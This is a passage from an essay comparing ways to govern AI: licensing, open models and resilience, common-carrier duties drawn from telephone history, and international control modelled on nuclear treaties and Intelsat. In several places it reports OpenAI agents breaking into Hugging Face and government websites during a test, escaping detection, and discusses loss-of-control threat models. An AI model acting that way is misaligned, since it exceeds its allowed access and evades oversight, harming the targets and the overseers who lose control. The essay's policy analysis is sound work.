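Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a version of the industrial comparison that is more awkward for Patel. In an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson, Clark likens AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once. No government would let such a factory run unobserved and only prosecute whoever misused the weapons. Banning the dangerous products would require somebody to watch what the factory makes, which would move Patel's position closer to licensing than he would like.

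Supporters of open models worry more about who controls AI. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, just as nobody can make a pen that can't be used to write blackmail letters. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore limit the public to a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But the people inside the company still have the full model. If AI becomes very powerful, so do they, and everyone else who wants power will try to join them, buy them or steal from them. A licensing board that decided who could enter this group might become the most powerful body in the world.

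Howard would regulate high-risk applications instead, and make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) shares the suspicion that a handful of companies are using fear of AI to lock everybody else out. But he worries most about cheap AI-assisted hacking of fragile infrastructure, and an open model with the necessary skills would make such hacking even cheaper.

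Howard is right that secrecy concentrates power, but it is less clear that publishing the weights spreads it evenly. Someone who runs a model in a data centre has more power than someone who runs the same model on a laptop. Patel, who shares Howard's fear of central control, calculates what it would cost a government to use an open model for mass surveillance. The United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras. Having a model examine one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens, would cost about $30 billion a year. If the price fell tenfold each year, as Patel expects, the same surveillance would cost $300 million a year two years later.

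Once an open model could do the surveillance, a refusal by Anthropic or Google to help the state would make no difference. Open models therefore protect well against a corporate monopoly but poorly against the state, which already has police and prisons. Patel concludes that only laws and political norms can prevent an AI surveillance state.

### Platforms, crime and shutdowns

The internet's openness did not keep power dispersed. Anyone may still set up a search engine, but in 2024 a federal judge found that Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches and had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. Openness also helped criminals. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI, and many victims never report it.

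Governments have learned to disconnect their own people. A government that licenses telephone and internet companies can order them to switch off mobile data, block particular services or stop exchanging traffic with the rest of the world. Access Now, a digital rights group, recorded 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since it began counting in 2016. Business Standard's *India records 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, among top globally* gives 304 for the previous year. The Indian Express' *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* reports that Myanmar had the most in 2025, with 95, but that democracies also shut down the internet, with India responsible for 65 that year and 920 of the 2,102 since 2016.

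The increase from 304 to 313 shutdowns means little by itself, because a short interruption in one district and a national blackout each count once. The length and method of shutdowns are more worrying. Iran cut off most of its population on 28 February 2026, and the blackout had lasted more than 80 days when Mozilla's *Growing darkness* (2026) described it in late May. Iran's president had ordered an end to it by then, but nobody knew how soon people could reconnect. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Deliberately forgotten*, find that shutdowns with no end date are increasing every year. York (2026), in *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, observes that authorities once used shutdowns rarely and now treat them as a standard response to political tension.

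Many governments prefer narrower blocks, which do less damage to business. 24 Kanal's *Интернет под давлением* reports 94 blocks of social networks and messaging services in 40 countries in 2025, up from 77 the year before. Russia and Iran are also developing "white lists", which let people reach only sites that officials have approved.

States kept their power over the cables and companies in their own territory even after the Commerce Department gave up its power over the internet's shared list of names. Shared control of the internet has therefore always coexisted with national governments' power to override it. The same would probably be true of AI. A government can easily block a foreign company's chatbot, but it would struggle to stop people from running model weights they had already copied.

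### What light rules caused

Light rules deserve some of the credit for the internet's benefits. Section 230 let a small website publish reviews or videos from millions of strangers without having a lawyer check each one. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that American liability rules like Section 230 explain much of Silicon Valley's lead over Europe and Asia. The benefits of light rules are even clearer for encryption. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself built-in access, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that courts and officials later reversed most of these policies, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

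But the early internet also depended on public research money and on telephone companies that had to carry calls to any internet provider. Alibaba and Tencent grew under heavy censorship in China, though the government also kept out many of their foreign competitors. Light rules seem to have mattered most for services built on users' contributions, since these faced the greatest legal risk.

The harms have different causes. Light rules can hardly explain internet shutdowns, which come from governments with strong powers over their networks. Much of the concentration arose because people join the networks their friends already use, though American regulators also let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012. Light rules contributed most to cybercrime, because software companies could usually disclaim liability for faulty products and so had less reason to fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early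 government action on security might have reduced the damage, at a time when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

They also acknowledge that with social media, market pressure failed to protect the public and regulators were slow. Investigators can usually establish why a car's brakes failed, but it is much harder to establish whether a recommendation algorithm made a teenager depressed, and researchers still disagree. Punishing harmful uses after the fact works only when somebody can prove who caused the harm, so the AI harms that are hardest to trace would need reporting rules or other protections from the start.

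### Surviving the first failure

Societies could learn from the internet's failures because they survived them. In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it disabled about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Within weeks, the Pentagon had funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to later attacks. But if the first serious failure of an AI system kills millions of people, a rule that Congress passes the next year will come too late for them. The slow spread of AI through the economy does not answer this objection, as those who make that argument acknowledge, because an attacker can use AI before hospitals and factories do.

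They reply that a society can prepare for harm without restricting AI models. They call this resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt. Someone who wants to use AI to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests, officials can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can try to get past these defences before a criminal does. Hospitals, schools and power grids can use AI to find weaknesses in their own software. These measures work whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one or none.

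Narayanan and Kapoor add that public models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions can provide a delay of a few months at most. That delay could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to repair their systems, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time. This version of resilience is compatible with some licensing. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more sceptical of sweeping measures, arguing that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the necessary remedies are closer at hand than either side admits.

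Resilience is a good defence against a biological attack because we know many of the steps an attacker must take and can obstruct several of them. It is a weaker defence against a very capable system escaping control, since nobody knows which steps such a system would need. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that encouraging open models would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course would be difficult with open models because nobody can recall them.

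Resilience also requires a lot from government. Congress would have to pay for defences in thousands of places, and agencies would have to work together and issue warnings quickly. The two authors doubt that the American government is good at any of this, and suggest that officials are tempted to restrict a few companies instead because that is much simpler. People who choose light rules because they distrust regulators would still need competent officials to make resilience work.

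### The normal-technology view after the 2026 incidents

In the spring of 2026, Derek Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted, but he thought its security dangers were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary rules. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in their May essay. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a similar concession about jobs but objects that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

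The break-in at Hugging Face in July is harder to reconcile with the case for light rules. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and Howard had argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. Howard could reply that running a test is a kind of use, but a regulator who waited for a product to reach the public would still have acted too late to prevent the attack.

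*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology that September, acknowledges several mistakes by its two authors. They had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities would grow, and so how quickly it would improve at hacking.

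They argue that the incidents support their belief in gradual change, because the public learned of the agents' misbehaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This is only partly convincing, because OpenAI failed to notice at the time that its agents had got into government websites. Even clumsy agents can escape detection when a company is not watching closely.

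Their proposals have also become less like the internet's early rules. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies organise themselves. Section 230 shields websites from liability, but these rules would make OpenAI responsible for its agents' break-ins. The authors expect investment in controlling agents can keep pace with their abilities, and they call the Morris worm a good analogy for what may be about to happen in cybersecurity.

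Evidence about AI's wider abilities is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list an August 2026 article arguing that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In the two case studies behind it, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that "superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. Common Dreams presents his warning as a reaction to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Nobody had verified the proof, but even a correct one would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI methods will advance much faster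 than the economy changes.

Rapid adoption of AI in dangerous work would be better evidence against their view. In 2025 they wrote that they had seen no examples of it, and that the speed of adoption was something to keep tracking. Their essay left out military AI, but the warning signs have appeared in the military. For example, American forces drew up plans to seize a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

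## The case for a duty to serve and emergency powers, as with telephone networks

American telephone companies were private businesses that could not choose their customers. A federal commission supervised their prices, and in wartime the president could take over their lines or close them. A similar arrangement for AI may appeal to people who distrust both state ownership and light regulation. AI companies would stay private but would have to sell to everyone on fair terms, and the government could override them only in emergencies that Congress had described in advance.

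### What a common carrier owes

A common carrier offers to carry goods, people or messages for the public, and so must serve anyone who asks and can pay. English courts put a similar duty on innkeepers at least as early as the fourteenth century, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026). A traveller turned away from the only inn at night had nowhere else to go, and the innkeeper could exploit that.

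The Communications Act of 1934 applied the principle to interstate telephone service and created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to enforce it. Section 201 requires carriers to provide service on reasonable request and to keep their charges and practices just and reasonable. Section 202 forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination between customers. A telephone company could charge less for calls at night, when its lines were idle, but it could not charge one bakery more than another because it disliked the owner.

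In return, the companies received protection. Section 214 required a carrier to obtain the FCC's certificate before building a new line, so a newcomer had to convince officials that the public needed the line. State regulators commonly let a single company serve each area and set rates that covered its costs plus a reasonable profit. By 1934 AT&T's Bell System had about 80 per cent of the market.

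### The year the Post Office ran the telephones

In July 1918, more than a year after entering the First World War, the United States took control of its telephone system. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, hold Albert Burleson largely responsible. Burleson, the postmaster general, had wanted public ownership for years. He told Congress that spies might learn military secrets from a private network and that a strike might paralyse it. Supporters admitted that no emergency existed yet, but wanted the president to have the power to act if one arose. Woodrow Wilson promised to use it only if telegraph workers went on strike. He signed the resolution granting that power on 16 July and took over the wires by proclamation six days later.

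The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told the companies' staff to carry on as before. The government guaranteed AT&T's dividend and accepted the risk of losses. Burleson introduced installation charges, raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent and approved higher local rates, but the system still lost money, and the Treasury paid AT&T about $9 million. Telephone workers in New England went on strike in April 1919. By summer the companies, the unions and the state regulators all wanted a return to private control, which came at midnight on 31 July, more than eight months after the fighting ended.

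Burleson used much of his power for a purpose that had little to do with the war. He believed the country should have one network, and he approved 34 mergers of competing telephone operations. A month after the armistice, the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its transatlantic cables with those of its rival, Western Union. Burleson gave Western Union the management of the cables and later removed its rival's directors and officers from control. An official who took charge of the AI companies in an emergency could hand Anthropic's models to OpenAI because he thought one national system would be more efficient.

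The episode gives less reason to worry that emergency control will become permanent. Congress had limited the takeover to the duration of the war, and customers knew the government was responsible for their bills. The congressman who had sponsored the resolution said he owed an apology for it if government control meant higher rates.

### Section 706

The president's emergency power over radio dates from the Radio Act of 1912, and Wilson used it in the First World War. Congress carried the power over into section 706 of the 1934 Act and extended it to telephone and telegraph lines in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* prints section 706 as section 606. In outline, the president may do the following:

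1. During a war, he may order carriers to give priority to messages that he considers essential to national defence. A carrier that obeys is exempt from penalties for treating its customers unequally.
2. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, he may suspend the FCC's rules for radio stations, close the stations, or let a government department use them.
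3. He may do the same to wire networks, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. This power ends within six months of the end of the war or threat, or sooner if both houses of Congress vote to end it.

The government must pay just compensation when it uses or controls a company's equipment. An owner who thinks the offer is too low receives 75 per cent of the offer and can sue for more. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order can go to prison.

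These limits are weaker than they look. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) objects that the law does not define "war" or "national emergency". The provision for a vote in Congress is probably void, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive actions by a vote the president cannot veto. Congress would then have to pass a new law, with two-thirds majorities if the president vetoed it.

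Presidents have rarely used the section. The FCC suspended amateur radio the day after Pearl Harbor, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *December 1941*. Two days later, Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the control of radio stations and on priority messages, which Harry Truman revoked in 1947. The White House also considered running broadcasts itself, but FCC chairman James Fly argued successfully that Bob Hope and other popular entertainers would make better propagandists than officials. Reason describes this as the closest the country came to a government takeover under the section.

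### The dispute over an internet kill switch

In June 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and give orders to the owners of critical infrastructure. Critics called it an internet kill switch, and the sponsors replied that the president already had one. Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* quotes a Senate committee's view that section 706 of the act let the president shut down a network but perhaps not take a smaller step, such as blocking one piece of malicious code. The sponsors said their bill would fill that gap.

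This was a reasonable argument, since a president who can only close a network or leave it alone may close it when a milder order would have been enough. But CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, pointed out that the bill did nothing to curb section 706, so the president would have gained the milder power while keeping the drastic one. Free Press (2011), which campaigns on media policy, complained that the bill defined an emergency vaguely and lacked effective checks. *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes an amendment that would have required Congress to approve any emergency lasting more than 120 days.

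In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests. *Senators Seek Ban on Internet 'Kill Switch'* (Horbrook, 2011) reports that the three senators condemned the shutdown and in February introduced a new version of their bill that expressly barred the president from shutting down the internet. Neither version became law. A later proposal, the *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* (Office of Rep. Eshoo), would have ended a shutdown after 48 hours unless Congress approved it with the support of a quarter of the minority party in each chamber. It would also have let congressional leaders agree to extend the 48 hours and required the government to compensate both customers and companies.

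Nobody has settled whether section 706 covers the internet. Supporters of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, wanted the FCC to have authority over those providers. Opderbeck points out that this authority might also bring the providers under the president's emergency powers. Making AI companies common carriers runs the same risk.

As written, the section would be a clumsy way to control AI. An order to close the lines into a data centre would cut off a model's customers, but the model could keep running on the computers inside. A new law could still borrow the section's requirements for a public proclamation, an end date and compensation. Even an imperfect law of that kind would improve on the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, because Congress would have decided in advance what counted as an emergency.

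### Windsurf and the case for neutrality

In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, whose popular coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off access to the models. A spokesperson cited limited capacity, but Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had its own competing coding tool. The purchase later fell through.

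Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to ban unjust or unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers in price, speed and access to models, and they model their draft law on section 202. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make the same case in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* explains that each major provider reserves the right to disconnect developers who compete with it. It also predicts that Congress will do nothing about this in the present political climate.

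Matt Huber and Holly Buck, whom Ramzanali and Rajan quote, go further and suggest regulating the largest AI systems as utilities, with reasonable rates and guaranteed access. The blogger vrypan (2026) argues in *LLMs should be common carriers* that customers should be able to use a model's output for any lawful purpose, including distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. vrypan would let providers charge as much as customers will pay, but a company could then avoid serving a customer it dislikes by quoting a prohibitive price. The 1934 Act prevented this by regulating prices as well as access.

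These proposals would affect Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons differently. Under vrypan's rule, Anthropic would have to sell Claude for both uses if the law allowed them. Under Ramzanali and Rajan's rule, it could probably keep both limits if it applied them to every similar customer, because that would not be discriminatory. People who want a duty to serve therefore need to specify whether it covers every lawful customer or every lawful use.

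Either duty would also restrain the government. An official who asked OpenAI to disconnect a newspaper or an opposition party would be asking it to break the law. A ministry would pay the same price as other large customers and wait in the same queue, unless an emergency law gave it priority. But under Ramzanali and Rajan's draft, providers could refuse anyone on a federal list of national security or law enforcement risks, so an administration could remove a critic's protection by adding the critic to such a list.

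### Telephone companies do not write the calls

American law defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A chatbot composes something new, so it fits much better under the law's definition of an "information service", which includes a capability for "generating" information. Information services are not common carriers. In January 2025 a federal appeals court classified even ordinary broadband as an information service and struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules. Making AI companies common carriers would therefore almost certainly require a new law.

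The difference between carrying speech and producing it matters most for safety. To refuse calls about poisons, a telephone company would have to listen to its customers' conversations, and the callers would supply all the dangerous knowledge. When someone asks Claude how to make a nerve agent, the knowledge comes from Claude. Many dangerous questions are also lawful to ask, because the crime lies in what the person intends to do with the answer, which the developer usually can't see. A duty to supply every lawful use would force the developer to answer these questions unless it could prove that the customer intended a crime.

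Ramzanali and Rajan recognise the problem and want exceptions for fraud and security risks, but their draft is badly worded. Read literally, it states that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against malicious activity, when it is evidently meant to allow the provider to do so. With that corrected, a developer could still refuse dangerous requests, but it could also call an unwelcome competitor a security risk, so somebody independent would have to check such claims.

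A duty to serve would also complicate liability. The law does not usually hold a telephone company liable for what callers say, partly because the company has to carry their calls. AI companies that had to serve everyone could reasonably ask for the same protection. But a developer trains the model that writes the harmful answer and can change how it behaves, so complete immunity would excuse carelessness. It would be equally unfair to force a developer to answer a question and then hold it liable for the answer. A duty to serve is easier to defend if developers can still refuse on safety grounds and are liable for carelessness.

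Developers may also claim that a duty to serve violates their freedom of speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated social networks' choices about which posts to show as protected expression and cast serious doubt on a Texas law that described the networks as common carriers. It is less certain that a model's output is anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. *Law and Technology*, a tracker of legal news, reports that xAI claims Colorado's law against AI discrimination would unconstitutionally force it to change the answers its chatbot, Grok, gives. A magistrate judge temporarily blocked the law in April 2026 without settling the question.

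The free-speech objection is much stronger against some duties than others. Claude could give the same answers if Anthropic had to sell Windsurf access at its published price, but the government would be rewriting what Claude says if Anthropic had to remove Claude's refusals. A company that claims a speaker's right to refuse will also find it harder to claim a carrier's immunity from liability for the answers it does give.

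### How a utility can keep its monopoly

Before the war, AT&T campaigned to be regulated as a private monopoly, as an alternative to public ownership. During the takeover, the government helped the company by guaranteeing dividends, raising rates and pressing competing systems to merge. In 1919 Burleson asked Congress to let telephone companies merge with a regulator's approval, and in 1921 Congress passed a law allowing this.

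Regulators later helped protect the monopoly. AT&T barred customers from attaching other companies' devices to its telephones, including the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece and kept conversations private. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948. The FCC ruled for AT&T seven years later, and a court overturned that decision in 1956. An AI utility might similarly persuade its regulator that a competitor's product endangered the system, and the claim would be more plausible for AI than it was for telephones.

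The usual justification for such protection is natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, think machine learning has some features of a natural monopoly. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while answering one more question is cheap, so the company with the most customers can spread its costs furthest. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* argues, however, that extra computing power brings diminishing returns and that its price is falling, both of which help latecomers.

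Janson and Yoo's history is a good reason for caution here, because they show that the early telephone system was not a natural monopoly. An operator could reach only about 10,000 lines from her switchboard, so a growing city needed more exchanges and expensive lines between them, and the cost per telephone rose as a company grew. Officials nevertheless believed monopoly was inevitable and helped to create one.

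Today's AI market is concentrated but unstable. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to models, OpenAI 27 per cent, Google 21 per cent and Meta 8 per cent. The squares of these shares, a standard measure of concentration, add up to about 2,800, and American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But OpenAI had held half the market two years earlier. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a temporary leader can still do lasting damage. This is fair, since a start-up with five days' notice can't wait for another company to take the lead.

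The best way to avoid repeating AT&T's history is to impose a duty to serve without protecting the company that bears it. Ramzanali and Rajan's rule would give no company an exclusive territory, a guaranteed profit or a say over who may enter the market. vrypan's right to distil would go further and let competitors use the leader's model to train their own. Carriers have not always had to serve their rivals. In the 1880s the Supreme Court held that railways had to carry passengers but not competing parcel companies. Another objection to a right to distil is that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards.

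Ramzanali and Rajan would still need to decide which companies their rule covers. Their draft applies to anyone who offers a foundation model across state lines, and it defines the term so broadly that a modest statistical program might count. It sets no minimum size, so a start-up with a dozen customers would have to publish its prices and service policies and defend any special terms it gave, even though its customers could all easily find another supplier.

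## The case for control by an international body

A licence or a duty to serve binds a company only where some government can enforce it. If American regulators stopped OpenAI from training a dangerous model, a developer in China could still train one, and people in Barbados would have no say in either decision. Supporters of international control want countries to make the final decisions about the most dangerous AI together. Governments tried to share control of nuclear technology in 1946 and failed, but the weaker arrangement they later agreed on has lasted almost seventy years.

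### The plan of 1946

Early in 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led the consultants who wrote the committee's report. Many of its ideas came from Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

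The consultants considered and rejected relying on inspection. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to detect when a nation's own engineers changed what a plant was used for. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Nations could carry on less dangerous work under licence. Inspectors would then have a much easier job, because any enrichment plant that the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

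The Authority would have no army. The consultants wanted its plants spread among many countries, so that a government could seize only those on its own territory. Other governments would learn of the seizure before that government had any bombs, and could respond by taking over the plants on their own territory.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations (UN). Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, adding punishment for violators and insisting that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes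 to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, which never came, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Historians dispute how much each of several causes contributed to the Baruch Plan's failure. One cause was the terms Baruch added, including a clause that removed the veto over punishments. Acheson and Lilienthal thought this clause was a mistake, because punishing a great power for building bombs would mean war whatever the voting rules were. The clause therefore added little to the plan and gave Moscow a good reason to reject it.

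Another problem was that the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the American navy began a series of atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

Stalin may also have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up a few days before the UN vote. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that a more generous American policy would have changed his mind. The historian Barton Bernstein blames both sides, arguing in a 1974 article that neither was ready to take the risks the other demanded. Congress, for example, passed the secrecy rules of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act during the talks.

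The causes suggest different lessons for AI. If Baruch's drafting was to blame, a better draft might succeed next time. If Stalin was always going to build a bomb, no draft will work until the leading countries would rather share control than try to win. The second explanation seems stronger to me, but nobody tested it by offering Stalin the milder plan.

### The bargain that came afterwards

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to help countries use nuclear technology and to check that they did not divert it to weapons. At first it could check only the materials and plants that a government had agreed to place under its safeguards.

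The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, greatly widened those checks. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire one and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, it may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes with help from other members, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

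This bargain abandoned the central idea of 1946, since it lets nations own the plants that Acheson's consultants wanted under international control. It is also openly unequal. India refused to sign partly because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else.

### Nine nuclear-armed states

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Six countries had probably built one by 1970, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect: the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and Israel, which has never admitted it. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea followed. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. A new country acquired the bomb about once every four years before the treaty and about once every fourteen years since.

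Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya gave up their nuclear weapons programmes before building a bomb. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia in the 1990s.

International nuclear control has also had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The nuclear-armed states still have around 12,000 warheads, down from a Cold War peak of about 70,000, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

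It is hard to tell how much of this record the treaty and the agency caused. Countries that did not want bombs were the most likely to sign, so a simple comparison of members with non-members overstates the treaty's effect. West Germany and Japan had less need for a bomb because they had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan stopped seeking one partly because Washington threatened to withdraw its support. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions has deterred many governments since the late 1970s. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the fact that willing countries sign first, and still found that membership made a country less likely to seek the bomb.

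The regime probably deserves a substantial share of the credit. Inspectors gave powerful governments evidence to act on, and leaders who feared a neighbour's programme had less reason to start their own if inspectors were checking the neighbour's. But the pressure on violators came mostly from the United States and its allies, and at times from the Soviet Union. An AI agency would have no similar backing if Washington and Beijing both ignored it.

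### Votes in proportion to telephone calls

An international body can also own and run a technology, as the Acheson group wanted. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought, describes one such body, Intelsat, which worked for several decades.

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, to build a world satellite network with other countries. The United States had the technology to build it alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and feared that AT&T would otherwise build a network serving only rich ones. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat.

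Members invested money, paid for the service and shared the returns. Their votes depended on how much they expected to use the satellites, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. That gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the vote at the start, and the rules kept it above half however many countries joined later. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American share, so the Americans had to persuade at least some Europeans. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members were still deadlocked after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it.

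Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had secured its early dominance by promising to renegotiate. From 1973 its vote could not exceed 40 per cent, and COMSAT began to hand over management. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened the organisation, which became a private company in 2001.

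### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill drafted a treaty based on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine countries would found a joint project to build artificial general intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four matter to the supply of advanced chips. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

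The United States would own 52 per cent and could win most votes alone. Releasing model weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centres down. If it is technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could use them.

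The second voting test, which requires the founders' consent, would restrain the United States more than the first. MacAskill would sell 23 per cent of the shares to later members, including companies, but only countries could vote. If companies bought that whole portion and the remaining shares all carried votes, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could pass the first test alone. The rule for unlocking the weights has a different weakness from Washington's perspective, because six other founders could satisfy it without American agreement.

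Countries that stayed outside the project but stopped training frontier models would receive cheap, restricted access to the project's models, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training would lose AI-related trade. This closely resembles the nuclear bargain, in which most countries give up a dangerous capability in exchange for its peaceful benefits, and it would invite the same complaint of unfairness. MacAskill admits that his list of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way for other countries to restrain the leading one.

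MacAskill is tentative about the scheme and says he does not plan to take the research further. The satellite precedent is also weakest on rival projects, where AI is most dangerous. Intelsat could do without the Soviet Union, whose rival network began in 1971 and stayed small, but a Chinese AI project outside MacAskill's consortium might be large and harmful. He would encourage China to join as an ordinary member, and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that easier, but China would have to accept an American majority.

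### Shared rules for national regulators

Civil aviation suggests a less ambitious model. The newsletter Regroup Playbook recounts how delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago in 1944 to write rules for international flight. The Americans, who made most of the aircraft, wanted open competition, while the British wanted an authority to allocate routes and control fares. The delegates never settled this and left routes to deals between pairs of countries. But they agreed on technical standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has kept these up to date since 1947, and national regulators enforce them.

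Under an AI equivalent, countries might agree on how to test models and report accidents while still disagreeing about chip exports. Regroup Playbook especially praises how aviation handles mistakes. Pilots and manufacturers can report a near miss without fearing that a court will use the report against them, though regulators still punish gross negligence.

Airlines follow the common rules largely because a country can keep out planes that don't. A cautious government could similarly bar developers that break the rules from selling in its country. That would protect its people from an unsafe product, but not from a model that escapes during a test in another country, as OpenAI's agents did.

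### What people are asking for

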